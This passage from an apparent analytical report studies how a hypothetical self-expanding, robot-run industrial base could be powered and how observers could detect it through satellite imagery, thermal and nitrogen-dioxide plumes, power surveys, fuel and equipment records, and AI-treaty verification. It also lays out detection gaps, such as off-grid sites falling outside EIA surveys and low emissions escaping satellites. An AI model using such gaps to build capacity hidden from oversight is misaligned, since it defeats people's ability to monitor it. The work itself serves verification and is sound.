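The iron-air batteries depend on a catalyst, made of iron, nitrogen and carbon, that speeds up the reaction with oxygen. Binder calls its durability the biggest open assumption in the battery design, because researchers have demonstrated it for only hundreds of hours. A battery that discharged for 12 hours every night would use the catalyst for about 4,400 hours a year. If the catalyst failed, simpler ones could replace it. This would reduce the battery's efficiency from 55 to about 50 percent, which a slightly larger solar field could offset.

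The speed of discharge may be a bigger difficulty. Form Energy's commercial iron-air batteries release their energy over 100 hours, while Binder's must do so in about 12. For the same stored energy, Binder's batteries must therefore deliver about eight times as much power, and from very light electrodes. Form's products are good evidence that the chemistry works, but not that a battery this light would work.

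Wind could lift the film off the ground. Binder compares the film to the plastic sheets that farmers lay over soil, but farmers usually bury the edges. His design holds the film down with 11 grams of steel staples per square metre, or roughly one ordinary garden staple for every two square metres. A gust of 72 kilometres an hour exerts a pressure about 250 times the film's weight. If only a tenth of that pressure acted as lift, each staple would have to hold about 4.5 kilograms, and in loose sand it might pull out. Quadrupling the steel would add only three or four hours to the payback time, so the base could use stronger anchors. Tearing, blown sand and dust might be harder to prevent, since the film lies directly on the ground.

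Scarce elements would not limit a base of this size. Binder calculates that the design would use up the world's known reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 terawatts, several times the world's present energy use and about 30,000 times the load of the reference base after five years. At his rates, 100 megawatts needs about 9 tonnes of iodine and 0.3 tonnes of caesium. The film for 3,200 megawatts needs about 10 tonnes of caesium and 290 tonnes of iodine, or 1 percent of annual world iodine production.

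The caesium might be hard to buy, because only a handful of mines have ever produced it in quantity. If the film were replaced every year, the base would also have to buy the same amounts again each time unless it recycled them. Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more.

### What an early base could use

An open base has little reason to take these risks, because it can buy silicon panels that work for decades. Short-lived film would matter only once the base had to make most of its own power equipment.

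Simplifying a silicon solar array would shorten its energy payback time only from five and a half months to four and a half in the basic example. Laying the panels flat on the ground, without frames, posts or sun-tracking mounts, would cut the energy needed to make the array by 38 percent. But flat panels in a desert would produce about a quarter less electricity than panels that follow the sun.

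Perovskite on glass is a more promising intermediate step. If making a panel takes roughly 150 megajoules per square metre, two thirds of it for the glass, the panel would generate that much energy in about two months at 18 percent efficiency. The base would also avoid the difficult work of purifying silicon and growing crystals, because factories can coat glass with perovskite at low temperatures. Lithium batteries would then take more energy to make than the panels.

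The table applies the earlier budget for the reference base to these options. It counts the energy for machinery, robots and power equipment but not for panel and battery factories, and it assumes no delays.

| Power supply the base makes for itself | Energy to make it (GWh) | Payback time | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon panels and lithium batteries | 1,035 | 14 months | 2.1 |
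| Perovskite on glass and lithium batteries | about 470 | 6 months | 1.5 |
| Binder's design, if it took ten times as much energy as he estimates | about 340 | 5 months | 1.3 |
| Binder's design, enlarged for winter and cloud | about 34 | 2 weeks | 1.0 |

The last two rows show that even if Binder's design took ten times as much energy as he estimates, the base would grow faster than it could with silicon. If his estimate is right, the base would double in about a year, as quickly as if it bought its whole solar plant, and making more machinery would become the main limit on growth.

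A base could work towards this while running on bought panels or gas engines. It could test small fields of film, and use strong light, heat and humidity to speed up ageing. AI might find better materials quickly, but testing them outdoors through every season would still take a year, and the reference base would double in that time. A cautious operator would therefore keep buying silicon panels for at least the first year or two, and switch to film only after test fields had survived storms and a full cycle of seasons.

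## What can be seen from the air and from orbit

Silicon panels, plastic film and gas engines have to stand outdoors, where satellites and aircraft can photograph them. An observer can look for the land a power plant covers, the heat it gives off and the gases it releases. Detecting a site is easier than recognising its purpose, because a solar farm that feeds a self-expanding base looks much like one that feeds a town.

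How much an observer can see depends first on how much ground each pixel covers. The table uses figures from *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022), a review of how researchers study energy equipment from above.

| Source of images | Width of one pixel on the ground | How often it covers a place |
|---|---|---|
| Drones, helicopters and low-flying planes | 5–10 cm | Whenever somebody flies |
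| Very-high-resolution satellites and aircraft | 0.3–5 m | Varies; customers can order new images |
| Sentinel-2 (European Space Agency) | 10–20 m | Every 5 days |
| Landsat 7 and 8 (United States) | 15–30 m | Every 16 days |

Sentinel-2 and Landsat images are free. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the lowest price, an image of the reference base's first solar farm would cost about $150.

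### Land

That farm, with 567 megawatts of panels, would cover nearly 10 square kilometres. After five doublings the panels would cover more than 300.

Researchers have searched the whole world for solar farms several times. A 2021 inventory by Lucas Kruitwagen and colleagues covered sites larger than one hectare and took 550 terabytes of images, a million hours of ordinary processor time and 20,000 hours on graphics chips. *Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) used the same minimum size but needed only 658 hours on graphics chips to scan the world for both solar farms and wind turbines. That computing cost at most about $2,000, not counting the images.

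The researchers used one program to decide whether each 4.7-metre pixel shows solar panels and a second to remove likely mistakes. They found 86,410 solar sites in images from the second quarter of 2024. They then ran the detection program on earlier images of each site, one for every quarter back to late 2017, to estimate when the site was built.

The program makes many errors on small sites. In a test on labelled images from 2018, it found 80 percent of the pixels that showed panels, and 58 percent of the pixels it marked were correct. It did much worse at picking out separate installations, matching only 20 percent of them, and about half of those it marked were real. Since it found most of the panel area, it probably missed mainly small sites or drew the outlines of larger ones badly. The reference base's first farm would fill about 450,000 pixels, nearly a thousand times the minimum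 size, so the program would be very unlikely to miss it altogether.

Robinson and colleagues estimated 574.5 gigawatts less solar capacity worldwide than the International Renewable Energy Agency reported for 2023. Much of the gap is probably small rooftop systems, which the agency counts but the program was not meant to detect, so the gap is a poor measure of how often the program misses large solar farms.

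An observer can also roughly estimate a solar farm's output from its area. The researchers assume that recent farms have 65.9 megawatts of panels per square kilometre. At that density, an observer would estimate that the reference base has 630 megawatts of panels and an average output of about 160 megawatts. The base would use only 100 megawatts because much of its summer output would go to waste, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit.

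Newer inventories cover more sites. *Solar Asset Mapper*, which the energy analysis group TransitionZero updates every quarter, listed about 105,000 sites covering a total of 29,793 square kilometres. The average site therefore covers 0.28 square kilometres, and the reference base's first farm would be about 34 times as large. By May 2026 the inventory had more than 108,000 sites in 191 countries, according to TransitionZero's *Spain's solar surge and the case for energy resilience* (2026). The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology's *Global 10m Resolution PV Power Plant Dataset (2019-2025)* combines this inventory with two others to map large solar plants from 2019 to 2025 at 10-metre resolution.

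A base that doubled every year would grow by about 19 percent between quarterly updates, so an inventory would record its expansion in several steps. Gas plants are much harder to find by area, because at the earlier figure of 40 acres per gigawatt, a plant for the reference base would need about four acres.

### Heat

Nearly all the energy a base uses ends up as heat. Furnaces lose heat through their walls, motors produce it through friction, and computer chips turn all their electricity into it. Aluminium smelting is a partial exception, because the metal stores roughly half the energy that goes into making it.

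Gas turbines add about 150 megawatts of waste heat, mostly in their exhaust, for every 100 megawatts of electricity they generate. Solar panels mainly move heat, by turning sunlight that would have warmed the ground into electricity that warms the factory instead. If the factories covered half a square kilometre, using 100 megawatts of electricity would release 200 watts of heat per square metre, close to the average sunlight a desert receives over day and night.

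A thermal camera records the infrared light that surfaces give off. Hotter surfaces give off more, so software can convert the brightness into a temperature. Thermal images taken from orbit usually have large pixels. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of how building materials affect city temperatures, notes that Landsat measures surface temperature every 16 days with 100-metre pixels. When the researchers compared a Landsat image of Detroit with their own simulation, the pattern of warm and cool areas was similar but the temperatures differed. They attributed the difference to corrections missing from the Landsat data, including one for the effect of the atmosphere.

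Pixels of that size are too coarse to count turbines. An exhaust stack with an opening of 7 square metres would fill less than a thousandth of a pixel. Even if the opening glowed like a solid surface at 500 degrees Celsius, the whole pixel would look less than one degree warmer. A large furnace hall would show up better, but it would be hard to distinguish from any other steelworks.

Repeated measurements can help show whether a site is operating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that infrared satellites could detect data centres in use, because their chips run constantly and the buildings may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day. Factories that run around the clock could show the same pattern.

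### How thermal images showed xAI's turbines running

Aircraft fly low enough to photograph each turbine separately. The best-documented case is at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, where there was a dispute over how many turbines were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, gives a chronology in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. It began investigating in the summer of 2024, after residents noticed the turbines on the site. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

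The centre then worked with Southwings, a group of volunteer pilots, to photograph the site from the air. The pictures, released on 9 April 2025, showed 35 turbines. Days later Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said that only 15 of them were running. Ordinary photographs could not show how many were running, because a turbine looks much the same whether it is on or off.

Southwings flew again with a thermal camera, and on 24 April the centre reported that more than 30 turbines were operating. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation that the centre represented, said nearly all were giving off significant heat.

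Although the centre was a party to the dispute, its reading of the images is convincing. A turbine that has been off for a long time has no hot exhaust, and supporters of the project later confirmed that the turbines had been in regular use. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* said that temporary turbines had powered the first group of computers until the site was connected to the grid. The chamber did not say how many had been running on the day of the flight.

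The images were much weaker evidence of how much electricity the site was producing. A turbine at half power also has hot exhaust, and one flight records only a few minutes of operation. An observer would need many flights or another kind of measurement to estimate energy use over a year.

Floodlight, a non-profit news organisation, later used the same method at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Its article *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* reports that it filmed turbines there with a thermal drone in late January 2026. The footage showed more than a dozen unpermitted turbines in use, according to *Unpermitted Turbines Fueling AI Data Centers and Polluting Communities*, published by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds Floodlight.

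### Exhaust

Burning gas in air makes some of the air's nitrogen and oxygen combine into nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs violet and blue light. A satellite can therefore estimate the amount of nitrogen dioxide below it by measuring how much of that light is missing from reflected sunlight, though only by day and when there is little cloud.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to the Southaven plant, using data from TEMPO, a NASA instrument that measures the air over the continental United States hourly during daylight. Each pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so the whole power plant fits inside one.

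Average nitrogen dioxide within 10 kilometres of the plant was 50 percent higher in April to July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, before the plant started. Calmer weather could not explain the rise, because the average wind had weakened by only about 15 percent. Nor could an older power plant 1.5 kilometres away, whose chimney monitors recorded only about 20 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour in both periods.

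To measure the plant's own emissions, the researchers rotated each clear image so that the wind always blew in the same direction, then averaged the images from each two-week period. This lined up faint plumes that might not show in a single image. To remove the pollution from Memphis, they subtracted the average pattern seen before the turbines arrived. They then multiplied the amount of gas across the plume by the wind speed to get the plant's emission rate.

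The team checked the method on seven American power plants that have monitors in their chimneys. The satellite estimates were too low by an average factor of 1.78, so the team multiplied the Southaven figures by that factor.

The first detectable plume, in December 2025, was 530 ± 220 kilograms an hour. The average after February 2026 was 870 ± 165. That was about 19 times the 47 kilograms an hour expected from the plant's permit, which covers 41 turbines with equipment to remove nitrogen oxides. Most of the turbines running had no such equipment. The method would not have detected emissions at the permitted level, so a satellite image that shows no plume is not evidence that no gas plant is there.

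Gauld and colleagues estimate 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour for turbines without that equipment. The table shows the result of applying this rate to the reference base, alongside the land the base would need if it ran on solar power.

| Time | Average load (MW) | Nitrogen oxides if all gas, without controls (kg per hour) | Area of panels if all solar (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 93 | 10 |
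| 1 year | 200 | 190 | 19 |
| 2 years | 400 | 370 | 38 |
| 3 years | 800 | 740 | 77 |
| 4 years | 1,600 | 1,490 | 153 |
| 5 years | 3,200 | 2,980 | 306 |

At this rate the base would reach 530 kilograms an hour about halfway through its third year. The base might be detectable somewhat earlier at a remote site, where there is less city pollution to subtract. A solar farm with the same output would be large enough to include in the inventories from the start.

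Neighbours of the Southaven plant began complaining about noise in November 2025, before the satellite detected the plant. The Southern Environmental Law Center describes the complaints as the first public sign that unpermitted turbines were running there. Satellite evidence from Colossus 1 is much weaker. The centre's timeline mentions a study that used NASA data and found a 3 percent rise in nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived, but traffic or weather could easily cause a change that small in a city.

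Gauld's team knew where to look, and finding a plant whose location is unknown is harder, though other instruments help. TROPOMI, a European instrument launched in 2017, passes over most of the world daily. *Supervised segmentation of NO2 plumes from individual ships using TROPOMI satellite data* (2022) reports that it can detect the exhaust of some individual ships, but that other sources interfere and plume-like shapes often appear where there is no ship. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (2026) describes software that finds plumes in images from EMIT, an instrument on the International Space Station. The software found nitrogen dioxide from several power plants, and many of its false alarms were over rivers, deltas and other water.

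Plumes of water vapour can also show how hard some power plants are working. Climate TRACE, which estimates emissions from individual sites worldwide, uses the visible plumes from wet cooling towers and chimney scrubbers for this purpose. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (Lancellotti, Malof and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 4 percent of plants have suitable plumes, and that the project uses average figures for the rest. Climate TRACE publishes new estimates every month, about two months after the period they cover. Most small turbines and piston engines have no wet cooling tower, so the technique would rarely help with a young gas-powered base.

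### Estimating a data centre's power from its fans

Epoch AI has developed a way to estimate how much power a data centre uses from the cooling equipment outside it. Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling system has to be large enough to remove it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, count the units and fans, and measure the fans. This takes very sharp images, with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. A statistical model based on hundreds of commercial products then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. The analysts use two formulas:

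computing power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = computing power × peak overhead for the whole site

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The whole-site overhead is usually 1.2 for the largest technology companies and 1.4 for others.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. In other cases with a reference value, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same data, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 percent of the time.

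Misidentifying the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, so the model cannot cover them.

The method would measure only part of a manufacturing base's power use. The servers that control the reference base's robots would draw only about 8 of its 100 megawatts. Much of the rest would go to furnaces and machine tools, which lose heat through walls, chimneys and roof vents. The amount of heat lost this way has no fixed ratio to the amount of cooling equipment.

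Small groups of servers are also harder to spot. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on how governments could enforce limits on AI hardware, cites an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The paper notes that this threshold rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. After one doubling, the reference base's servers would draw 16 megawatts, which is above the threshold.

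### Detection and recognition

Even specialists who track data centres rarely find one from images alone. Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, Epoch AI's analysts searched satellite images of the county, found newly cleared land, and confirmed that they had found the site by comparing its buildings with those at a known Amazon site in Indiana. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent.

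The Federation of American Scientists likewise concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. One of its examples is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, but nothing that identified the site as a data centre. The developer announced the project in October, and analysts could then use images to check its claims. The company said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but images showed that part of the foundations was still missing that month and that the frame was unfinished in August.

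Epoch AI tells a data centre from a warehouse by its visible combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Other features have to be found in documents. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) separates them with a statistical model trained on public disclosures, and treats borderline results as probabilities.

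A self-expanding base would be harder still to recognise because nobody has built one, so analysts have no example to compare it with. An automatic search would also produce many false alarms. Suppose a program could recognise such a base reliably but flagged 1 percent of ordinary solar farms by mistake. Among 108,000 sites it would raise about 1,080 false alarms, and if only one base existed, an analyst would have to check hundreds of ordinary solar farms to find it.

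Size would narrow the search. TransitionZero added 2,085 sites in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Solar Asset Mapper detects 34.9% year-on-year surge in global installations* (2026), and its total mapped capacity rose by about 60 gigawatts. Even if all of that increase came from the new sites, they averaged less than 30 megawatts each. The reference base's first farm would be about 20 times as large. In its fourth year, the base would overtake the 5.2-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi, which would cover about 90 square kilometres at the same spacing as the base's.

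A large off-grid site would also have an unusual layout. Most solar farms of this size export their electricity on high-voltage lines, and the pylons are visible in high-resolution images. A solar farm whose cables ended at a group of factories would deserve a closer look, although it could still be an ordinary business. For example, Envision's ammonia plant at Chifeng runs largely on its own wind and solar power, and several AI data centres have gas plants with no grid connection.

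Rapid growth would give observers repeated chances to see inside the base's buildings. The Federation of American Scientists notes that images taken before a roof goes on can show a building's foundations and internal layout, and that sites change much less once construction ends. A base that doubled every year would always be under construction, and about half its buildings would be less than a year old at any time.

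## What power records, purchases and past secret programmes reveal

Satellite images can show an off-grid power plant and suggest its size. Records from utilities, suppliers and governments can show who owns it, how much fuel it burns and how far the owner plans to expand. Some of these records, including the main American survey of power plants, leave out bases with no grid connection, but others include them.

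### What a utility learns from a connection

A utility usually learns about a large factory long before it opens, because the application for a grid connection gives the site and the expected demand. Engineers then do a load study, which models how the new demand would affect nearby lines and substations. For this they need to know the peak demand, how suddenly demand can change and when it will grow. The reference base would have to either disclose that it expected to use 200 megawatts after one year and 3,200 after five, or file new applications as it grew.

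Once the factory is running, its meter typically records electricity use every 15 minutes or hour, and the pattern can hint at the work inside. Smelters and AI servers draw nearly constant power, arc furnaces cause sharp swings, and factories that depend on human shifts often use less power at night or at weekends. A large machinery plant whose power use never dropped at those times might have very few workers.

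The public sees much less. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026), about 1,735 larger power companies and 1,700 smaller ones report their yearly sales, and 63 organisations that balance supply and demand on the grid report hourly figures. The agency, which compiles the government's energy statistics, describes companies, states and regions in this data, not individual customers. The reference base would use about as much electricity as 80,000 American homes, which would stand out in the sales of a small rural utility but not in those of a large state.

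### Official surveys and the off-grid gap

Form EIA-860 is the US Energy Information Administration's yearly survey of power plants. Its instructions require an existing plant to report if its generators have a combined rating of at least 1 megawatt and if the generators, or the site around them, can exchange power with the local or regional grid. The reference base's first 600 megawatts of panels would far exceed the size threshold, but without a grid connection, the base would not have to report them.

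Even a small emergency connection would bring the base into the survey, because the second test covers the whole site. Some data centres that developers describe as off-grid would therefore have to report. A plant that meets both tests must report its exact coordinates, its generators and batteries, and the owners of the pipelines that supply its gas. It must also report most new generators up to five years before they start operating.

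A second survey, EIA-923, covers electricity generation and fuel use. SEIA's *EIA Generation Forms*, a guide from the American solar industry's trade association, gives the same two tests for whether a plant must report to it. An off-grid plant of any size therefore falls outside both surveys.

The gap comes from EIA's forms and probably not from the law. The statute behind the forms covers owners of businesses "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption", which appears to include a large off-grid factory. EIA could therefore probably ask such sites to report if it rewrote the tests for who must file.

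EIA is already trying to find generators that its main survey misses. In February 2026 it began asking state agencies for lists of backup generators with air permits, on a new form, EIA-860S. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of ten states and the District of Columbia objected that the law lets EIA demand information from businesses but not from states. They also argued that EIA could ask the generators' owners directly. The permits exist regardless of who has to supply the data.

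Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that on 27 November EIA proposed a yearly national survey of data centres of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 respondents. EIA's pilot surveys ask about yearly electricity use and on-site generation, according to a letter from its administrator. The reference base's servers would draw 8 megawatts, well above the threshold, but whether the base had to respond would depend on whether EIA counted servers inside a factory as a data centre.

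EIA is ending its survey of solar panel shipments, one record of equipment purchases, because it no longer considers the data worth the effort. The survey had 26 yearly respondents. A group of solar manufacturers objected that it helped officials enforce trade rules and monitor the domestic supply chain.

| Record | What it shows | Does it cover a fully off-grid base? |
|---|---|---|
| Utility application and load study | Site, expected demand and growth | No |
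| Utility meter | Electricity use through the day | No |
| EIA-860 | Location, generators and gas pipelines | No |
| EIA-923 | Electricity generated and fuel burned | No |
| Air permit | Engines, turbines and allowed emissions | Usually, if it burns fuel |
| Fuel supplier's accounts | Gas or diesel delivered | Yes, if it buys fuel |
| Equipment orders and customs records | Turbines, panels and batteries | Yes, for equipment it buys |

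### Fuel, permits and equipment

Gas leaves the most regular record. To serve a customer, a pipeline company has to build a branch line and meter station, together called a tap, and then measure every delivery for billing. Operators of American pipelines that cross state lines also publish the volumes scheduled at their delivery points each day. Operators of pipelines within a single state generally do not have to, so an observer may need the supplier's cooperation or a court order to get these figures.

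An observer could estimate the base's power fairly well from its fuel deliveries. The reference base would burn 0.57 million cubic metres of gas a day, which could supply 100 megawatts at 40 percent efficiency, 125 at 50 percent or 150 at 60 percent. Knowing which type of generator the base used could narrow that range. Rising deliveries would also show how fast the base was growing, which a single photograph cannot show.

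Air permits list equipment before it runs, but the list can be incomplete. xAI's Memphis application covered fewer than half the turbines later photographed there, and its Southaven permit also covered fewer turbines than the site held. Permits are therefore useful mainly for working out where to look and which company to ask.

Solar equipment leaves many records when the base buys it and few afterwards. A shipping container holds roughly 600 large panels, so the reference base's first million panels would fill about 1,700 containers. Its batteries would add more than 400 containers weighing 38 tonnes each. To keep doubling, the base would have to double these orders every year. If it started with 600 megawatts of panels, it would be buying about 19 gigawatts in its sixth year, an amount few buyers order.

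*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' public statements and confidential documents to find hidden data centres. This works best when few companies make the product, so it would work well for large gas turbines but less well for piston engines and solar panels, which have many more makers.

These records are most useful while a base is open. A closed solar base would buy little energy equipment and no fuel, although it might still need thousands of tonnes of carbon a year to make silicon. By then it would probably be large enough to stand out in satellite surveys.

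### How the CIA read the Urals power network

The best historical test of power data as a clue to secret industry is the Soviet nuclear programme. In the 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much uranium the Soviet Union was enriching for weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. At the time, enrichment took enormous amounts of electricity, and a plant's output rose in proportion to the power it used.

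Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, which the CIA released in 1994, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves estimated that power. Reeves had once controlled electricity flows around Boston. In August 1958 he found a photograph of the control room for the Urals power network in *Ogonyok*, a Soviet picture magazine. A large wall board appeared to show the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations. Censors had covered the names and meters, and the magazine had cropped the edges.

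The three most important nuclear sites were Kyshtym, which made plutonium; Verkh Neyvinsk, which enriched uranium; and a third site near Nizhnyaya Tura, whose purpose was unknown. CIA economists were trying to estimate the sites' electricity use by subtracting ordinary consumption from the region's total generation. Reeves instead worked out which power lines served each site and how much power they could deliver. Some managers doubted that either method would work.

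Reeves began with a hydroelectric station near Perm. It had 24 small generators, so its panel on the board was unusually long, and he recognised the arrangement of its lines from a diagram in a Soviet trade journal. According to published reports, two of those lines ran to a substation serving Sverdlovsk, which let him identify another panel and follow the lines to more stations. Rows of dots appeared to represent generators. Two stations had eight and five dots, matching the numbers of generators a British delegation had seen there in 1957.

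He spent months working out the rest. Lowenhaupt lists 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war, four from visiting delegations and about 25 local photographs. Balloon cameras had also photographed the strips of forest cleared for power lines in the region. A less tightly cropped copy of the magazine picture showed signs of another substation at Verkh Neyvinsk.

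The picture did not show one important line, which Soviet publications described as running from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk. A book celebrating 40 years of power in the Urals gave its length as 102 miles, but when Reeves measured that distance along the railway from Nizhnyaya Tura, it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk. He eventually concluded that three 220-kilovolt lines and seven 110-kilovolt lines supplied the enrichment complex.

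In April 1959 he estimated that the enrichment plant received 1,000 megawatts, give or take 15 percent, or about half the power used by the American plant at Oak Ridge. He put the Kyshtym reactor at 150 megawatts, give or take 30 percent, and the third site at no more than about 100. For comparison, the CIA's 1961 *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR* put the region's generating capacity at about 6,500 megawatts.

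Three months later an American U-2 spy plane photographed Verkh Neyvinsk and Nizhnyaya Tura. Detailed study of the photographs showed that Reeves's estimate for the enrichment plant was only about 10 percent too high. This is unusually strong evidence for the method because he made the estimate before the photographs existed.

Reeves could work from outside the secret sites because public power stations and transmission lines served them. An off-grid base would have no such lines, but its own power plant would stand beside it. If somebody found the site, an observer could count the engines or measure the panels directly.

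### What the power estimate missed

A plant's output is hard to estimate from its power supply without knowing its efficiency. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that by 1965 American intelligence had identified every Soviet centre for making weapons uranium and plutonium, and had reasonably accurate estimates of the power going into the enrichment plants. But it knew little about the plants' efficiency, so its estimates of how much uranium they could produce were very uncertain.

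The analysts also missed a change from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges. In the diffusion plants they knew about, compressors pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through only slightly more easily, so the gas has to go through hundreds or thousands of barriers. A centrifuge spins the gas at high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall, and it needs no huge compressors.

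A typical diffusion plant used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours for an amount of enrichment that takes a modern centrifuge plant about 50. Modern centrifuges could therefore match the output of a 900-megawatt diffusion plant with about 19 megawatts. Even if early Soviet centrifuges used five times as much power as modern ones, a centrifuge plant with the same output would have needed less than 100 megawatts, which is smaller than the 150-megawatt margin of error in Reeves's estimate.

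The Soviet Union started a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 at Novouralsk, the closed city that the CIA called Verkh Neyvinsk, so centrifuges were already running there when Reeves made his calculation. The first part of a much larger plant opened by 1962, and the whole plant was operating by 1964. The diffusion plants' heavy power use had led analysts to the site, but a 1964 American intelligence estimate wrongly judged significant centrifuge production unlikely, partly because the diffusion plants were so large.

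Power data would stay useful for longer in detecting a factory that makes steel and aluminium from ore, because the best metal plants already use no more than about twice the theoretical minimum energy and so cannot cut their use fiftyfold. The base's purchases would affect its energy use more than any remaining efficiency gains, since assembling bought parts takes roughly a tenth as much energy as making machinery from ore. An observer who knew only the base's electricity use could therefore misjudge its output by a factor of ten. Delivery records would help by showing whether the base received ore or finished parts.

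Ordinary factories were also harder to find than nuclear plants. Bukharin thinks American intelligence may have missed the Soviet factories and institutes in Moscow and other cities that made non-nuclear warhead parts, because they had no distinctive features. Most workshops in a self-expanding base would look just as ordinary, so its power plant could be more noticeable than its products.

Even with good photographs, analysts needed months to work out how much electricity and cooling water a Soviet nuclear plant used. In *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls expecting quick answers, but the work was slow because Soviet engineers had designed their plants differently from American ones.

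The Soviet programme also had far more potential informants than an automated base would. More than 18,000 prisoners worked at Novouralsk in 1950 and 1951, and German scientists who returned home gave the West much of its early information. A base run by robots might employ very few people, so observers would rely more on its suppliers, neighbours and former business partners.

### Hidden cryptocurrency mines

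Utilities can sometimes find much smaller loads. Cryptocurrency miners run specialised computers almost continuously, and some steal the electricity. In August 2026 police found 11 mining machines in a garage in the village of Pikino, near Moscow. As Ishshuev reports in *Mining farm near Zelenograd found through abnormal electricity use* (2026), someone had altered the meter to undercount the electricity, but consumption was still unusually high, which prompted the inspection. Eleven such machines typically draw 30 to 40 kilowatts, less than a two-thousandth of the reference base's load.

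Malaysia has found such mines on a much larger scale. Its police and national utility seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, an average of about 25 per raid, according to official figures cited in *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026).

These cases show that even small loads can attract attention when a utility is losing money. They are weak evidence about paying customers, whom a utility has less reason to investigate. They also offer no direct way to find an off-grid base, which has no utility meter to check.

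### Would electricity expose an undeclared data centre?

Inspectors enforcing a treaty limiting AI development would similarly need to find undeclared data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, proposes monitoring power use to find them. If a site used an abnormal amount of electricity, officials could inspect it in person. The draft adds that governments could share electricity data more easily than most other intelligence because it is less sensitive.

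Koopmanschap and Barten are more cautious about what such data can show. Data centres draw a high, steady load all day, but so do many other sites, including smelters, chip plants, paper mills, chemical works and cryptocurrency mines, of which EIA has identified 137 in the United States. A utility would notice a 10-megawatt load but could not tell from its size alone whether it came from AI chips. At 1 megawatt a data centre resembles a large hospital or a cold store, and at 100 kilowatts it is one of millions of ordinary business customers.

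The method also needs the utility's cooperation, and a site that generates its own power leaves no utility record. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore recommend combining power data with images, which may show suspicious cooling equipment at a site with normal electricity use. Power data may also reveal that a normal-looking building uses too much electricity.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes monitoring off-grid generation as well as the public grid. It estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts, which is slightly more than the reference base draws at the start. It also warns that covert power on this scale may be possible, since some naval reactors produce up to a few hundred megawatts. This option is open mainly to governments, because private groups cannot readily buy naval reactors.

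A factory network would be easier to find than a data centre in one respect, because the energy needed to make metal changes far more slowly than the energy needed for computing. According to the same study, AI chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year, so the power needed for a given amount of computing halves in roughly 18 months. Power data therefore becomes a weaker clue to AI as chips improve, much as it became a weaker clue to uranium enrichment when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion.

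The base would be harder to recognise, though, because many ordinary factories draw similar loads. Fast growth would be more distinctive. Many factories use 100 megawatts, but very few double their demand every year for several years.

The base's computers could be another clue. At 30 robots per server, controlling 20,000 humanoids would take about 5,300 AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data tracing 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They suggest that further work would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. A young base's chips could easily be among that million. If the base grew a hundredfold without improving its computers, it would need more than 500,000 chips, about half of that million.

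### How much warning there would be

The time between noticing a base and its reaching a given size depends on how fast it doubles:

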